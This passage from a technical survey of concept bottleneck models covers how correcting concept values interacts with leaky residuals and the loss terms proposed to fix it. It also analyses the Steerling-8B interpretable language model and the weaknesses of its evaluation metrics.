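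Deleting a property tests whether the model's answer depends on it, while replacing its value tests whether the new value is enough to change the answer. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability methods, makes this distinction and notes that the deletion test also depends on an erasure method that removes only the intended property. Replacement is easier in a model with a supervised part, s, because each known factor has its own place in s.

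According to the summary of earlier work in *Response-Relevant Information Is Not Sufficient for Neural Training-State Equivalence* (2026), a good intervention changes one intended factor, leaves the rest as intact as possible and tests a prediction about the direction of the effect. Giving a hybrid model true values for its known factors should improve its answers, and giving it wrong values should make them worse. *Concept Labels Are Not Enough* (2025) tests both on the bird photographs. True attributes improved the answers of a design called LDCBM more than those of a concept embedding model, and wrong attributes harmed them more, which suggests that LDCBM relied more on its attributes.

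Zabounidis and colleagues also proposed giving the model the residual from a different, randomly chosen input. The table shows the expected results if the annotated factors are complete.

| Change to the embedding | Predictor relies on s | Predictor relies on r |
|---|---|---|
| True factor values in s | Answers improve where s was wrong | Little change |
| Factor values from a random input in s | Accuracy collapses | Little change |
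| Residual from a random input in r | Little change | Accuracy collapses |

If the known factors are incomplete, replacing the residual r with a random one should reduce accuracy even in a good model, because part of the answer has to come from r.

A strong response to corrections also doesn't show that the residual r is unimportant. Debot and Marra point out that a model can use its factors heavily and still keep a lot of task information in r. The response depends, too, on the architecture and on whether the corrected values resemble those the predictor received in training. Still, when Debot and Marra penalized reliance on r, models did respond more to corrections.

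### How a residual can cancel a correction

Suppose r contains an exact copy of a factor's score s, and the final predictor computes

score = a·s + b·r.

While r equals s, all weights with a + b = 1 produce the same score, so the ordinary task loss is the same for all of them. Suppose training ends with a = 0.1 and b = 0.9. For an image with s = r = −1, the score is −1. Correcting s to 1 has almost no effect, because it only raises the score to 0.1 − 0.9 = −0.8. With a = 1 and b = 0, the same correction would have raised the score to 1.

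Correcting s can also destroy useful information that leaks through it. In the earlier example of leakage, scores of 0.9 and 0.6 both meant that the factor was true, but they also carried information about the label. Replacing either score with 1 removes that information, so the correction can make the prediction worse even though the new value is true. A separate residual avoids this particular problem because the correction doesn't overwrite it.

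### Can leakage be harmless?

Espinosa Zarlenga argues that researchers should control leakage, the extra information in the factor scores or a residual, instead of trying to eliminate it. He disputes the common view that leakage necessarily makes corrections unreliable and a model uninterpretable. Some critics also worry that leakage encourages shortcuts or makes corrections fail on unfamiliar data. He considers these safety concerns legitimate but sets them aside because shortcuts affect neural networks in general.

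His main argument is that annotations are usually incomplete, so a model without leakage has to give up accuracy. He calls leakage benign if it meets two conditions. For a hybrid model, where C stands for the true factors, X for the input and Y for the task label, they are:

- **Sufficiency:** I(Y; r | C) ≈ I(Y; X | C). The residual supplies all the information about the label that is in the input but missing from the known factors.
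- **Localisation:** I(Y; sᵢ | r, all other s) ≈ I(Y; Cᵢ | all other C). Each factor's own slot adds as much information about the label as the true factor adds to the other factors.

In the earlier task with three independent factors, the label was "yes" if at least two were true, and only two of the factors had annotations. If r contains the third factor, it supplies the missing 0.5 bits, so sufficiency holds exactly.

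In this example, the localisation condition fails even if s holds the two annotated factors perfectly. The first factor adds 0.31 bits of information when only the second is known, but 0.5 bits when r also reveals the third. These amounts differ because the factors work in combination, even though all the information is in the right place. So failing the localisation condition isn't always a sign of a bad split.

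#### Training with all factors corrected

To encourage sufficiency, Espinosa Zarlenga adds a loss that he calls L_int. During training, the model makes a second prediction with every known factor set to its true value, and L_int is the task loss of that prediction:

L_int = average loss of f(C, r) against the true label.

For cross-entropy, the lowest value that the best possible predictor can reach is

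H(Y | C, r) = H(Y | C) − I(Y; r | C).

The first term on the right depends only on the data, so minimising the loss maximises the information that r adds to the known factors. The proof assumes that a correction leaves r unchanged and that the predictor can represent the true probabilities of the labels. The experiments use linear predictors, which can't always represent those probabilities.

L_int also addresses the problem of the copied score. When the network mispredicts a factor, the copy in r is wrong too, but the second prediction receives the true value in s. A predictor that relies on s then has a lower loss than one that relies on the copy. This difference comes mainly from images on which the network makes mistakes. If the network has memorised the factors of every training image, the copy is always right and relying on s does little to lower L_int.

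There is no such proof for localisation. Espinosa Zarlenga suggests that L_int encourages it indirectly, because using the slot where the true value appears is simpler than storing the factor again elsewhere. As evidence, he took an ordinary bird classifier and chose 22 units near its output. He never trained them to predict attributes, but overwrote them with true attribute values when computing L_int. After training, the units' own values predicted their assigned attributes with an average AUC of 80.79%, and correcting them improved the species predictions.

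#### The model with 500 free units

His main example is a hybrid model with 500 free units, trained on the bird photographs with the reduced set of 22 attributes. Correcting more attributes improved its accuracy only with L_int. After several corrections, the model with L_int was more accurate than a non-leaky bottleneck given all 22 true values. The bottleneck's final predictor had learned from true attributes only.

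Before any corrections, the hybrid model classified 73.31% of the birds correctly, compared with 47.61% for the non-leaky model. The two models predicted the attributes almost equally well, with average AUCs of 93.65% and 93.90%.

To compare how the models used the attributes, Espinosa Zarlenga listed the five largest weights in each model's final layer for every species. On average, 4.31 of the five were the same in the hybrid and non-leaky models. Two non-leaky models with different random seeds shared 4.45, which was not significantly different. A hybrid model trained without L_int shared only 2.01 with the non-leaky one. Five inputs picked at random from the hybrid's 522 would include, on average, about 0.05 of the non-leaky model's top five, so chance does not explain the overlap. He found the same pattern with lists of other lengths.

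The largest weights don't show how much the remaining inputs contribute. If five attributes each have a weight of 1 and 500 free units each have a weight of 0.1, the free units together can affect the score more than the attributes do. The size of a weight also depends on the range of its input, and the free units aren't limited to values between 0 and 1 as the attribute scores are.

The results show that corrections can be effective even with a large residual, but they are weaker evidence that the hybrid model is as interpretable as the non-leaky one. Espinosa Zarlenga says it is unclear under what definition leakage would make a model less interpretable, but Debot and Marra's independence score provides one, since it measures how often the answer changes without r. Espinosa Zarlenga also argues that no model can fully explain its predictions when its factors are incomplete. A non-leaky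 bottleneck can, in the sense that its answers depend only on the factors it reports, though many of those answers are wrong. His stronger argument is that a partial explanation of a more accurate model may be more useful when the alternative is a model that is right less than half the time.

#### Other data and other designs

With all 112 bird attributes, every leaky design responded to corrections even without L_int, though some barely did. Some models' accuracy stayed flat, but only on the incomplete set, where the predictor needs information from outside the attributes.

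L_int also helped on four other data sets, including everyday objects with automatically generated factors and scenes with ambiguous annotations. The scene data had 717 classes with only about 20 images each, so a residual could easily memorise the training images. To prevent this, Espinosa Zarlenga tested versions that randomly switched off 75% of the residual units during training.

On the animal pictures with only nine attributes, ordinary bottlenecks that leaked information through their factor scores were at first more accurate than the non-leaky model. Their accuracy then fell as attributes were corrected, as expected if each correction overwrote leaked information.

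### How a correct value can make the answer worse

A correction may move the predictor's answer in the wrong direction. Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues (2026), in *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-Based Models*, prove that this can happen when localisation holds exactly and sufficiency holds almost exactly. Espinosa Zarlenga, a co-author of the paper, had already written that his two conditions don't guarantee useful corrections, because a correction's usefulness also depends on the final predictor.

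They define intervention harm as the rise in average loss after replacing a set S of predicted factors with their true values, while r stays fixed:

harm(S) = average loss after correcting S − average loss before any correction.

A positive value means the corrections made the predictions worse on average. This is partial harm if S contains only some of the known factors, and endpoint harm if S contains all of them.

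The proof uses a small example with one known factor C and one missing factor U. Both are 0 or 1 with equal probability, independently of each other. The true answer is Y = C + bU, where b is greater than 1. The network's prediction of the known factor, s, is wrong with probability p. Its residual doesn't store U directly, but records whether U differs from the predicted factor:

r = 0 if s and U are equal, and r = 1 if they differ.

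The final predictor reverses this by comparing s with r to recover U. It then outputs s + b × (the recovered U). As long as nobody changes s, the recovered U is always correct, even if s is wrong.

Take b = 10 and an image with C = 1 and U = 0, so the right answer is 1. Suppose the network wrongly predicts s = 0.

| | s | r | Recovered U | Output | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before correction | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
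| After correction | 1 | 0 | 1 | 11 | 10 |

The correction fixes the known factor but makes the predictor get the missing one wrong, because r was computed with the old value of s. In general, the average squared error rises from p to b²p, an increase of (b² − 1)p. For example, with p = 0.01 and b = 10, the error rises from 0.01 to 1.

Localisation holds exactly, because s provides 1 bit about the answer once r is known, as much as C provides on its own. The gap in sufficiency is the uncertainty about whether s is wrong, which is about 0.08 bits when p = 0.01. Lowering p makes this gap arbitrarily small, and raising b can then make the harm arbitrarily large.

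Raising b can make the harm in the theorem arbitrarily large, but it also spreads out the answers. Relative to the variance of Y, the harm is always less than 4p, and it is about 4% in the example with p = 0.01. Still, every correction of a wrong factor in this example makes the answer worse.

The example also doesn't meet the sufficiency condition exactly. If r stored U itself, the condition would hold exactly and corrections would remove all the error. Training with L_int would favor that change. So the theorem shows that nearly meeting the two conditions isn't enough to prevent harm, but it doesn't show how often models trained with L_int have this problem.

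### Correcting only some of the factors

L_int covers only the case in which every factor has its true value. Users of a model with dozens of factors will usually check only a few of them, which leaves the predictor with a mixture of true values, predicted values and an unchanged residual. Verghese and colleagues think this mixture may be unlike anything the predictor met in training. This can happen even with complete annotations. For example, if someone corrects the colour of a bird's breast but not the related colour of its underparts, the combination may be one that no bird has.

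They therefore added a monotonic loss, L_mono, which penalises individual corrections that make the prediction worse. In each batch of training images, it works as follows:

1. Choose a random set of factors S and set them to their true values.
2. Choose one more factor i and correct it too.
3. Penalise any rise in the task loss caused by the extra correction:

max(0, loss after correcting S and i − loss after correcting S).

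The penalty, L_mono, is zero if the extra correction helps or changes nothing. The researchers computed it for five random choices per batch because 50 factors have far too many combinations to test them all. L_mono can change the residual and the final predictor, but they stopped it from changing the factor predictions directly, because the network might otherwise reduce the penalty by predicting the factors less accurately.

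#### Simulated data

In the simulations, five factors had annotations and between two and fifteen others did not. The researchers tested all 32 sets of corrections to the five known factors and all 120 orders of making them. Without either extra loss, 84% of the orders passed through a state that was worse than making no corrections. L_int removed the harm at the endpoint, but some harm from partial correction remained. Adding L_mono reduced the largest harm from partial correction by up to 99.7%. At moderate weights, the two losses changed task accuracy by at most 0.043 percentage points.

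As the missing factors became more important for the task, endpoint harm increased and more of the orders became harmful, but the largest partial harm did not increase.

#### Bird photographs

For the bird experiment, Verghese and colleagues chose 80 sets of 50 attributes each, with some sets revealing more about the species than others. The annotations described the individual photograph, unlike those in the incomplete benchmarks covered earlier. For each set, they trained three hybrid models with 32 residual dimensions: one without a correction loss, one with L_int, and one with both L_int and L_mono. They then corrected the attributes of the test images in 512 random orders.

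Without a correction loss, correcting all 50 attributes raised the average loss by 0.0198. With L_int, the same correction lowered it by 0.0019. The table compares L_int alone with the combination.

| | L_int | L_int and L_mono |
|---|---|---|
| Largest partial harm, averaged over models | 0.0054 | 0.0004 |
| Correction orders with a harmful intermediate state | 91.2% | 51.4% |
| Species accuracy before corrections | 78.21% | 78.11% |
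| Squared error of the attribute predictions | 0.1558 | 0.1461 |

The model without a correction loss had a species accuracy of 77.94%, slightly below both of these. Adding L_mono to L_int lowered accuracy by 0.10 percentage points, a small but statistically significant difference. The squared error on the attributes was lowest without a correction loss, at 0.1410, so the correction losses also made the attribute predictions slightly worse.

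Verghese and colleagues counted any state as harmful if its average loss was more than 0.00000001 above the starting point, so the 91.2% includes very small increases. The harm was small, since a rise of 0.0054 in this loss corresponds to a fall of about 0.5% in the typical probability given to the correct species, for example from 50% to 49.7%. L_mono reduced that fall to about 0.04%. These figures are averages over 2,374 test images, so a correction could have a much larger effect on a particular bird.

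The experiment also corrected attributes in random order. An expert would probably start with the attributes that look most wrong or matter most, and the experiment doesn't show whether those orders are safer. It also doesn't test corrections on different data, such as photographs from a different camera. Corrections did more harm of every kind when the set of attributes contained less information about the species, as one would expect if the predictor had to rely more on combinations of s and r.

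### Updating the residual after a correction

In the example from the proof, the correction fails because the residual r stays the same after s changes. Marcou and colleagues' 2026 residual stochastic concept bottleneck model (Res-SCBM) instead updates r when someone corrects a factor.

For each image, the network predicts a joint bell-curve distribution over the scores of the known factors and the residual. The distribution has an average and a variance for each score, and a covariance for each pair of scores. The scores are on the logit scale, where 0 means a probability of 50%, −1 means about 27% and 2 means about 88%.

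When someone corrects the known factors from their predicted averages μ_s to new values s*, the averages and covariances of the residual scores become

new average of r = μ_r + Σ_rs Σ_ss⁻¹ (s* − μ_s)

new covariance of r = Σ_rr − Σ_rs Σ_ss⁻¹ Σ_sr.

Here Σ_rs contains the covariances between residual and factor scores, Σ_sr is its transpose, and Σ_ss and Σ_rr contain the covariances within the factor scores and within the residual. The formula is the standard rule for updating one part of a jointly Gaussian vector after learning the value of another part.

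Take one factor and one residual dimension, both with a variance of 1, and a covariance of 0.6. Suppose the predicted factor score is −1 and the correction sets it to 2:

shift in the residual's average = 0.6 ÷ 1 × (2 − (−1)) = 1.8

new variance of the residual = 1 − 0.6² ÷ 1 = 0.64.

If the residual's average was 0 before, it is now 1.8. The variance falls because knowing the factor removes some of the uncertainty about the residual. If the covariance were 0, neither the average nor the variance would change.

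The model then turns each residual score into a probability and draws a 0 or 1 from it. In the example, the chance of a 1 rises from 50% to about 83%. The final predictor receives these binary values and the corrected factors. A correction also updates factors that nobody has checked, so correcting a bird's breast colour can change the predicted colour of its underparts.

A corrected factor can't have a probability of exactly 0 or 1, because its score would be infinite. Marcou and colleagues instead use the 5th or 95th percentile of the probabilities that the model predicted for that factor in training.

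The model was trained on the factor labels and the task, with a penalty that discourages unnecessary dependencies between scores. Training also used a version of L_int in which the final predictor receives the true factors and the updated residual.

#### What happened when they corrected factors

On the birds with 22 attributes, Res-SCBM's accuracy rose from 68.2% without corrections to above 90% with all attributes corrected. The linear classifier that received only the true attributes reached 84.9%, so Res-SCBM must have combined them with other information from the image. Its accuracy was close to the concept embedding model's when all attributes were corrected and higher when only a few were, which is useful because each correction takes an expert's time.

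In Marcou and colleagues' experiments, L_int mattered most when the residual was large. With 20 residual dimensions, correcting attributes improved accuracy even without L_int, though less than with it. With 500 dimensions and no L_int, accuracy stayed almost flat as they corrected more attributes. With L_int, accuracy rose in much the same way for both sizes. All versions predicted the attributes about equally well, so the difference came from how the final predictor used them.

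The results on animals were weaker. With all 85 attributes corrected, Res-SCBM was still less accurate than the classifier that used only the true attributes, which reached 100%. On both animal data sets, the first few corrections made the attribute predictions slightly worse before further corrections improved them again.

These experiments don't show how much updating r helps, because Marcou and colleagues did not compare the model with a version that keeps r fixed. When trained with L_int, Espinosa Zarlenga's hybrid model also responds strongly to corrections, even though its residual stays fixed. L_int may therefore account for much of the effect in both models.

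Correcting a known factor may also fail to change the residual because the update uses their covariance for a single image, which can be close to zero even if the two are strongly related across images. For example, birds with black wings might usually have a high value in one residual dimension. But if the network predicts both values separately from each photograph, its error about the wings may be unrelated to its error about the residual. Correcting the wing colour then doesn't change the residual. Marcou and colleagues acknowledge this limit and suggest training the model to have stronger covariances.

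In the example from the proof by Verghese and colleagues, s and r are independent across images but can depend on each other within a single image. If the network is unsure about s but can see that U is 0, r must equal s, so the two rise and fall together. If U is 1, they move in opposite directions. A covariance predicted separately for each image could capture both cases, so correcting s would also flip r and give the right answer.

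Such covariances take a lot of computation to predict when the residual is large. With 22 factors, the network has to predict 903 variances and covariances for every image if the residual has 20 dimensions, and 136,503 if it has 500.

### Is a moving residual a gain for interpretation?

Whether the residual r should change depends on why someone is changing the known factor. If a radiologist tells the model that a bone spur is really an artefact, she is giving it new evidence about the X-ray, so it can reasonably update its other inferences from the same image, including the unnamed ones in r. But if she wants to know how much the model's answer depends on bone spurs, everything else should stay fixed, because updating r would mix the effect of the bone spur with the effects of whatever usually occurs with it.

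As a simplified example, suppose the final score is 0.5·s + r, and the correction again moves s from −1 to 2. The factor's own contribution rises by 0.5 × 3 = 1.5, and the residual's contribution rises by 1.8. The total change is 3.3, more than half of which comes through an unnamed dimension. Someone who saw only the total would conclude that the named factor has more than twice its real weight. In the earlier example, removing the correlation between a known and an unknown factor likewise raised the known factor's weight from 1 to 1.5.

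The update also relies on correlations from the training data. In the retinal images covered earlier, the camera model was correlated with the patients' ethnicity, so correcting the camera label could make a model of this kind change what r represents about the patient. This might improve predictions for the hospitals in the training data but worsen them for a new hospital that uses the same camera.

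Unlike an ordinary hybrid model, the covariances show which dimensions of r would move with which factors, and this may give hints about what those dimensions represent. Marcou and colleagues plotted the covariances for two animal pictures and found that the patterns differed between dimensions and between pictures. A name given to a dimension based on one picture might therefore not fit the other.

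Updating the residual r when a known factor is corrected can improve predictions if the correlations used for the update still hold. But it also mixes the factor's direct effect with the effect of the update, which makes the result harder to explain. The two effects are easy to separate by making each correction twice, once with r fixed and once with r updated. The change with r fixed is the factor's direct effect, and the rest comes through the update. Tests that insert random factor values also need a fixed r, because a fall in accuracy could otherwise come from changes to the residual.

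## Does the split work inside a large language model?

Most of the models covered so far classify or redraw images using at most a few hundred annotated factors. A large language model has to continue text on almost any subject, so it needs far more factors, and people can't annotate a trillion words.

Two earlier designs offered partial solutions. Ismail and colleagues (2024) introduced concept bottleneck generative models, which generate data from both a supervised part and an unsupervised channel. According to *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026), the channel captures whatever a fixed list of concepts leaves out. An extra loss pushes the channel's embeddings toward right angles with those of the known concepts, but this does not prevent duplication. Sun, Oikarinen and colleagues (2025) applied the bottleneck to large language models and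 used ChatGPT to define the concepts for each data set, such as sport, business and technology for a collection of news articles. Madsen and colleagues consider such lists far too narrow for a general language model.

Their own model, Steerling-8B, has about 8 billion parameters and 33,732 known concepts. Their employer, Guide Labs, released it in early 2026. It is a diffusion language model, which learns to fill in tokens (words or pieces of words) after a random share of them is replaced with a mask symbol. It writes text in blocks of 64 tokens and can fill in the tokens within a block in any order.

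### Where the labels come from

Madsen and colleagues produced the concept labels almost entirely by machine:

1. Mistral-Small, a language model with 24 billion parameters, wrote 10 to 15 short tags for each of 44 million passages. A passage, or chunk, had about 150 tokens of ordinary text or 256 tokens of mathematics or code.
2. A clustering algorithm sorted the 14 million different tags into 80,000 groups. The researchers discarded about 17,000 incoherent groups, had Mistral-Small name the others, and merged near-duplicates. They also added about 126 labels for properties such as tone.
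3. A smaller network learned to assign the concepts to chunks and then labelled about 11 billion of them.

The labels are often only loosely right. Mistral-Small rated the smaller network's labels on new chunks at an average of 2.94 out of 5, where 3 means the concept is moderately present and 2 means the connection is weak. In small samples from the earlier steps, people gave ratings about 0.4 points higher than Mistral-Small. Even a supervised part that matched these labels perfectly would therefore often flag concepts barely present in the text.

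### The concept module

For each token position, the main network computes an embedding h with 4,096 numbers. An ordinary language model multiplies h by a matrix W to give every word in its vocabulary a score, called a logit. Steerling-8B first splits h into three parts:

h = k̂ + û + ε, where k̂ = Σ kᵢKᵢ and û = Σ uⱼUⱼ.

Each known concept i has a learned direction Kᵢ and an activation kᵢ between 0 and 1. The model also has 101,196 unlabeled "discovered" concepts, with directions Uⱼ and activations uⱼ. The last part, ε, is what remains after subtracting the other two. In the terms used so far, k̂ is the supervised part, and û and ε together form the residual part, although Madsen and colleagues use "residual" only for ε.

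Since W is linear, the logit of a word y splits in the same way:

logit of y = k̂ᵀW_y + ûᵀW_y + εᵀW_y.

The first term splits into one contribution per concept. If a concept about tenancy law has an activation of 0.8, and its direction adds 2.5 to the logit of "landlord" at full activation, the concept contributes 2.0 to that logit. In the final model, k̂ uses only the 32 strongest known concepts and û only the 128 strongest discovered ones, so a logit has at most 160 concept contributions plus one from ε.

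### How training fills the three parts

The total loss adds four terms. One is the usual loss for predicting hidden tokens, and another compares the known concepts with the labels. A label applies to a whole chunk and doesn't indicate which words express the concept, so the model first computes the probability that the concept occurs at least once:

probability for the chunk = 1 − (1 − k at token 1) × (1 − k at token 2) × …

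The product runs over the hidden tokens. Activations of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.5 give a probability of 1 − 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.64. This suits the labels, but it doesn't determine where the concept appears. A hundred tokens with an activation of only 0.01 each give almost the same probability, 0.63, without marking any word as expressing it.

The reconstruction loss trains û to match h − k̂*, where k̂* is what k̂ would be with the correct labels. The fourth term, the independence loss, penalises the covariance between k̂ and û, much like the cross-covariance penalty of Cheung and colleagues. This loss trains only û.

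Madsen and colleagues also used teacher forcing, in which the word predictor sometimes receives k̂* instead of the model's own k̂, and h − k̂* instead of û. They did this because the model's own concept predictions are unreliable early in training, and because the word-prediction loss could later cause leakage in the activations. They lowered the share of substitutions from 100% to 50% during the main training run and then to zero. In a test with smaller models, lowering the share for known concepts to zero during the main run did not change language ability, but it reduced how well each concept's direction matched its name, from a score of about 3.7 to 2.6 out of 5.

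Finally, to discourage the model from relying on ε, they applied dropout, which randomly removes some of ε during training. The rate was 10% in the main run and 30% afterwards.

The reconstruction target has an odd consequence. Madsen and colleagues write that ε is zero when û reaches its target, but this holds only if the known concepts are also right. If û equals h − k̂*, then

ε = h − k̂ − û = k̂* − k̂,

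so ε contains exactly the correction that the known concepts need. Suppose a concept is present and its activation should be 1, but the model predicts 0.2. Then ε supplies the missing 0.8 of the concept's direction. If a user now corrects the activation to 1 and leaves ε alone, the total rises to 1.8. The trained model won't hit its targets this precisely, but the example shows how a true value could again make a prediction worse.

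### What an exact sum proves

Madsen and colleagues stress that the split of each logit is exact. This is true, but the definition of ε guarantees it for any k̂ and û. One could take an ordinary language model, choose a random direction q, and write

h = 3q + (h − 3q).

This sum is also exact. Removing 3q while keeping the other part fixed changes every logit by exactly the amount the formula predicts, even though q means nothing and the model never used it.

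The same definition means that, after training, k̂ + û + ε always equals h unless someone edits the parts. The word predictor then receives the same numbers as it would without the concept module, so deleting the module would not change the output. The split can therefore affect ordinary predictions only by changing how the network learns to compute h during training.

Madsen and colleagues warn that an exact split is not enough, because ε could account for most of each prediction and leave the split "algebraically exact but practically vacuous". They rely on losses and metrics to prevent this. They claim that the concepts have valid names and account for most of each prediction, and this claim depends on the metrics. They don't claim to explain the 32 layers that produce h.

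#### Why they kept ε

The clearest way to rule out an empty split would be to drop ε and predict words from k̂ + û alone. Madsen and colleagues tried this in a model with about 1.5 billion parameters. Its loss on new text was higher than that of the same design with ε from the start, and it stayed higher. On HellaSwag, a test where the model picks the most plausible of four endings, it scored about 31%, compared with 36% with ε. Random guessing gives 25%, so removing ε eliminated nearly half of the model's lead over chance. They judged this drop in performance too large, especially since it might grow in a larger model.

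Part of the loss may come from saving memory. The directions of the discovered concepts would fill a very large matrix, so Madsen and colleagues built all of them from 256 shared directions. This makes the matrix about 15 times smaller in the 8-billion-parameter model, but it also lets û vary in only 256 dimensions, so ε has to carry much of what the known concepts leave out. When they removed this limit in the smaller model and kept ε, the concepts' share of the logits rose from about 80% to 90%. A model with neither the limit nor ε would show how much of the drop on HellaSwag comes from the limit.

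The limit also affects how to interpret their test of whether more discovered concepts help. Raising the number of discovered concepts from three to five times the number of known concepts brought no measurable gain, so they kept the smaller number. But all the added concepts were new mixtures of the same 256 directions, so adding them couldn't extend the range of embeddings û can represent.

### Does the model still work as a language model?

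Steerling-8B was trained on 1.2 trillion tokens, then on 150 billion tokens of "mid-training" with more mathematics and code. The table combines its scores with compute ratios from Guide Labs' *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026), a summary page with the same title as the paper. The base models were tested on seven tasks, and the versions trained to follow instructions, shown in the other column, were tested on a different set of six.

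| Model | Training compute relative to Steerling-8B | Base model, average score | Instruction version, average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steerling-8B | 1 | 51.6 | 33.6 |
| LLaMA2 7B | about 2 | 48.2 | 27.9 |
| DeepSeek 7B | about 2 | 49.3 | 37.4 |
| LLaDA 8B | about 2 | 61.8 | 54.7 |
| OLMo 2 7B | about 4 | 67.3 | 51.7 |
| Gemma 1 7B | about 5 | 60.4 | – |
| LLaMA3 8B | about 16 | 60.0 | 55.4 |

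Guide Labs says the base model scores within about 10% of the others on average and ahead of those with comparable compute. The first claim is roughly right, since the other six average 57.8. The second is true of LLaMA2 and DeepSeek but not of LLaDA, another diffusion model, which scored ten points higher with about twice the compute. The gap is wider among the instruction versions, where Steerling-8B scored 12 points below the average of the other five.

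This comparison doesn't isolate how much the concepts hurt performance, because Madsen and colleagues trace several weaknesses to other choices, such as hiding too many tokens late in training and using too little mathematics and code.

Small models trained with and without the concept module give a fairer comparison. Madsen and colleagues trained both versions at several levels of compute, as diffusion models and as ordinary next-word predictors. They conclude that the module raises the loss by a small amount that doesn't grow with scale. The fitted loss fell slightly faster with compute in the models that had the module. Madsen and colleagues attribute this to a handicap in the smallest models, where the module accounts for up to 89% of all parameters, compared with about 4% in Steerling-8B. The fits give no sign that the penalty grows, but they don't establish its size at 8 billion parameters.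 Measuring that would require a second 8-billion-parameter model trained on the same data without the concept module.

### Do the metrics improve with scale?

Madsen and colleagues measured four properties. Concept loss is the error in predicting the labels, and independence loss is the covariance penalty. Concept contribution is the share of the logits that comes from k̂ and û. Known concept alignment is Mistral-Small's rating, from 1 to 5, of how well the words that a concept's direction promotes match the concept's name.

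All four measures improved with more compute in the small models. Increasing model size mainly improved concept loss and independence loss, while adding training text mainly improved alignment. The next table shows Steerling-8B's results after each stage of training, along with two predictions for the mid-trained model based on the small models. One uses only total compute, and the other uses model size and the amount of text separately.

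| Metric | Main training | Mid-training | Instruction training | Predicted from compute | Predicted from size and text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concept loss (lower is better) | 0.002 | 0.002 | 0.002 | 0.002 | 0.002 |
| Independence loss (lower is better) | 1.907 | 1.546 | 2.863 | 2.157 | 0.624 |
| Concept contribution (higher is better) | 0.851 | 0.876 | 0.893 | 0.915 | 0.844 |
| Known concept alignment (higher is better) | 3.73 | 3.77 | 3.81 | 3.87 | 3.97 |

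The predictions for contribution and alignment were fairly close. For independence loss, Madsen and colleagues emphasise that the mid-trained model's 1.546 was better than the 2.157 predicted from compute alone. But it was much worse than the 0.624 predicted from size and text, using a formula that had fitted the small diffusion models better. After instruction training, the loss was above both predictions.

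Independence also got worse within the main training run. The loss stayed low for about two-thirds of the run, then rose sharply to a peak of about 2.7. Madsen and colleagues suggest it rose because the model had to fill in more hidden tokens at once and was relying more on its own concept predictions. During mid-training they added a penalty on the covariance between ε and k̂, and the loss fell by 19%. They are unsure why it rose again in instruction training, but suggest that the concepts in a question may differ from those in its answer.

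The paper describes its scaling results as covering three orders of magnitude of compute. The small models with a concept module spanned only a factor of about 31, from 10¹⁹ to 3.1 × 10²⁰ operations. Steerling-8B used about 250 times as much compute as the largest of them, so the evidence for the upper part of the range comes from a single model.

### What the metrics can miss

#### Concept loss

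The reported concept loss of 0.002 is no evidence that the model detects concepts accurately, because it is averaged over 33,732 concepts, nearly all of which are absent from any given chunk. In a held-out sample, the labelling network assigned about eight concepts per chunk. A predictor that ignored the text and gave every concept the same probability, 8.3 ÷ 33,732 ≈ 0.00025, would have a loss of about 0.0023. The model may well do better than this, since the reported figure is rounded and the number of labels per chunk may differ in the test data. A more informative measure would be how many of the concepts it ranks highest are actually present.

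#### Concept contribution

The contribution metric adds up absolute values:

contribution = (|k̂ᵀW_y| + |ûᵀW_y|) ÷ (|k̂ᵀW_y| + |ûᵀW_y| + |εᵀW_y|).

Madsen and colleagues measured shares of the logit instead of the size of ε because a large ε may have little effect on the predicted word. That is sensible, but their metric uses absolute values, which hide cancellation. If the known concepts contribute +5, the discovered concepts −5 and ε +1, the concepts' share is 10 ÷ 11, or 91%. Yet the two sets of concepts cancel out, and the logit of 1 comes entirely from ε.

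Cancellation isn't the only problem. A language model chooses between words by comparing their logits, and a contribution that is the same for every word has no effect on the choice:

| Word | Known concepts | Discovered concepts | ε | Logit | Contribution metric |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "cat" | 5 | 4 | 1 | 10 | 90% |
| "dog" | 5 | 4 | 0 | 9 | 100% |

The metric is at least 90% for both words, even though ε alone makes "cat" more likely than "dog". Applying the split to the difference between the two logits would show this.

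The metric also counts discovered concepts as explained. These make up three-quarters of all the concepts and have no names until someone interprets them, so 87.6% is an upper limit on the share that comes from labeled concepts. Separate figures for k̂ and û would be more useful, as would Debot and Marra's independence score, with û and ε fixed at their average values.

#### Independence loss

The independence loss detects only linear dependence. Madsen and colleagues argue that this is enough, because the logits are a linear function of k̂ and û. If the covariance between k̂ and û is zero, the variation in a logit splits into a part from k̂ and a part from û, with no shared part.

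But even with zero covariance, û can still encode combinations of known concepts. For example, if û encodes whether a text is about exactly one of "law" and "housing", the penalty can fail to remove this information, and the split then assigns its effect to a discovered concept. Removing the contributions of both known concepts would therefore leave some of their influence in place.

The loss also depends on the size of the vectors. If training halved û everywhere, the loss would fall to a quarter, although û and k̂ would be as closely related as before. This makes changes in the loss between models or stages of training harder to interpret. A correlation, which adjusts for size, would not have this problem.

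#### Known concept alignment

Alignment tests whether a direction promotes suitable words, not whether the model activates the concept in suitable texts. Madsen and colleagues point out that no training objective directly rewards alignment, which makes the scores more convincing for the main training run. However, mid-training included short phases that rewarded the model for producing words typical of a concept when someone adds its direction, so later scores are less independent of training.

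### Do the names fit?

Madsen and colleagues asked people to judge the names of the known concepts. For each concept, they listed words that are unusually common in the chunks labelled with it, measured by

lift = frequency of the word in those chunks ÷ its frequency in all chunks.

Nine people looked at word lists for 100 concepts, wrote their own names for the concepts, and rated whether the words in each list formed a recognisable concept. They judged the words recognisable in 55% of responses, borderline in 27% and incoherent in 17%.

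Eight people then rated several names for each of 34 concepts from 1 to 5, without knowing where the names came from. The machine-written names averaged 3.98 and the human-written names 3.50. Names borrowed from similar concepts scored 2.72 or 2.08, depending on how the researchers chose them, so the raters were distinguishing names that fit from names that were merely plausible. The machine-written names did better even though Mistral-Small had worked from groups of tags, while the people who wrote names had seen the same word lists as the raters.

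The result supports the way Madsen and colleagues name concepts, though it covers only 34 concepts, about 0.1% of the total. It is not direct evidence about Steerling-8B, because the word lists came from labelled training text, not from the model. A name can describe the labelled texts well even if the model's activation follows something else.

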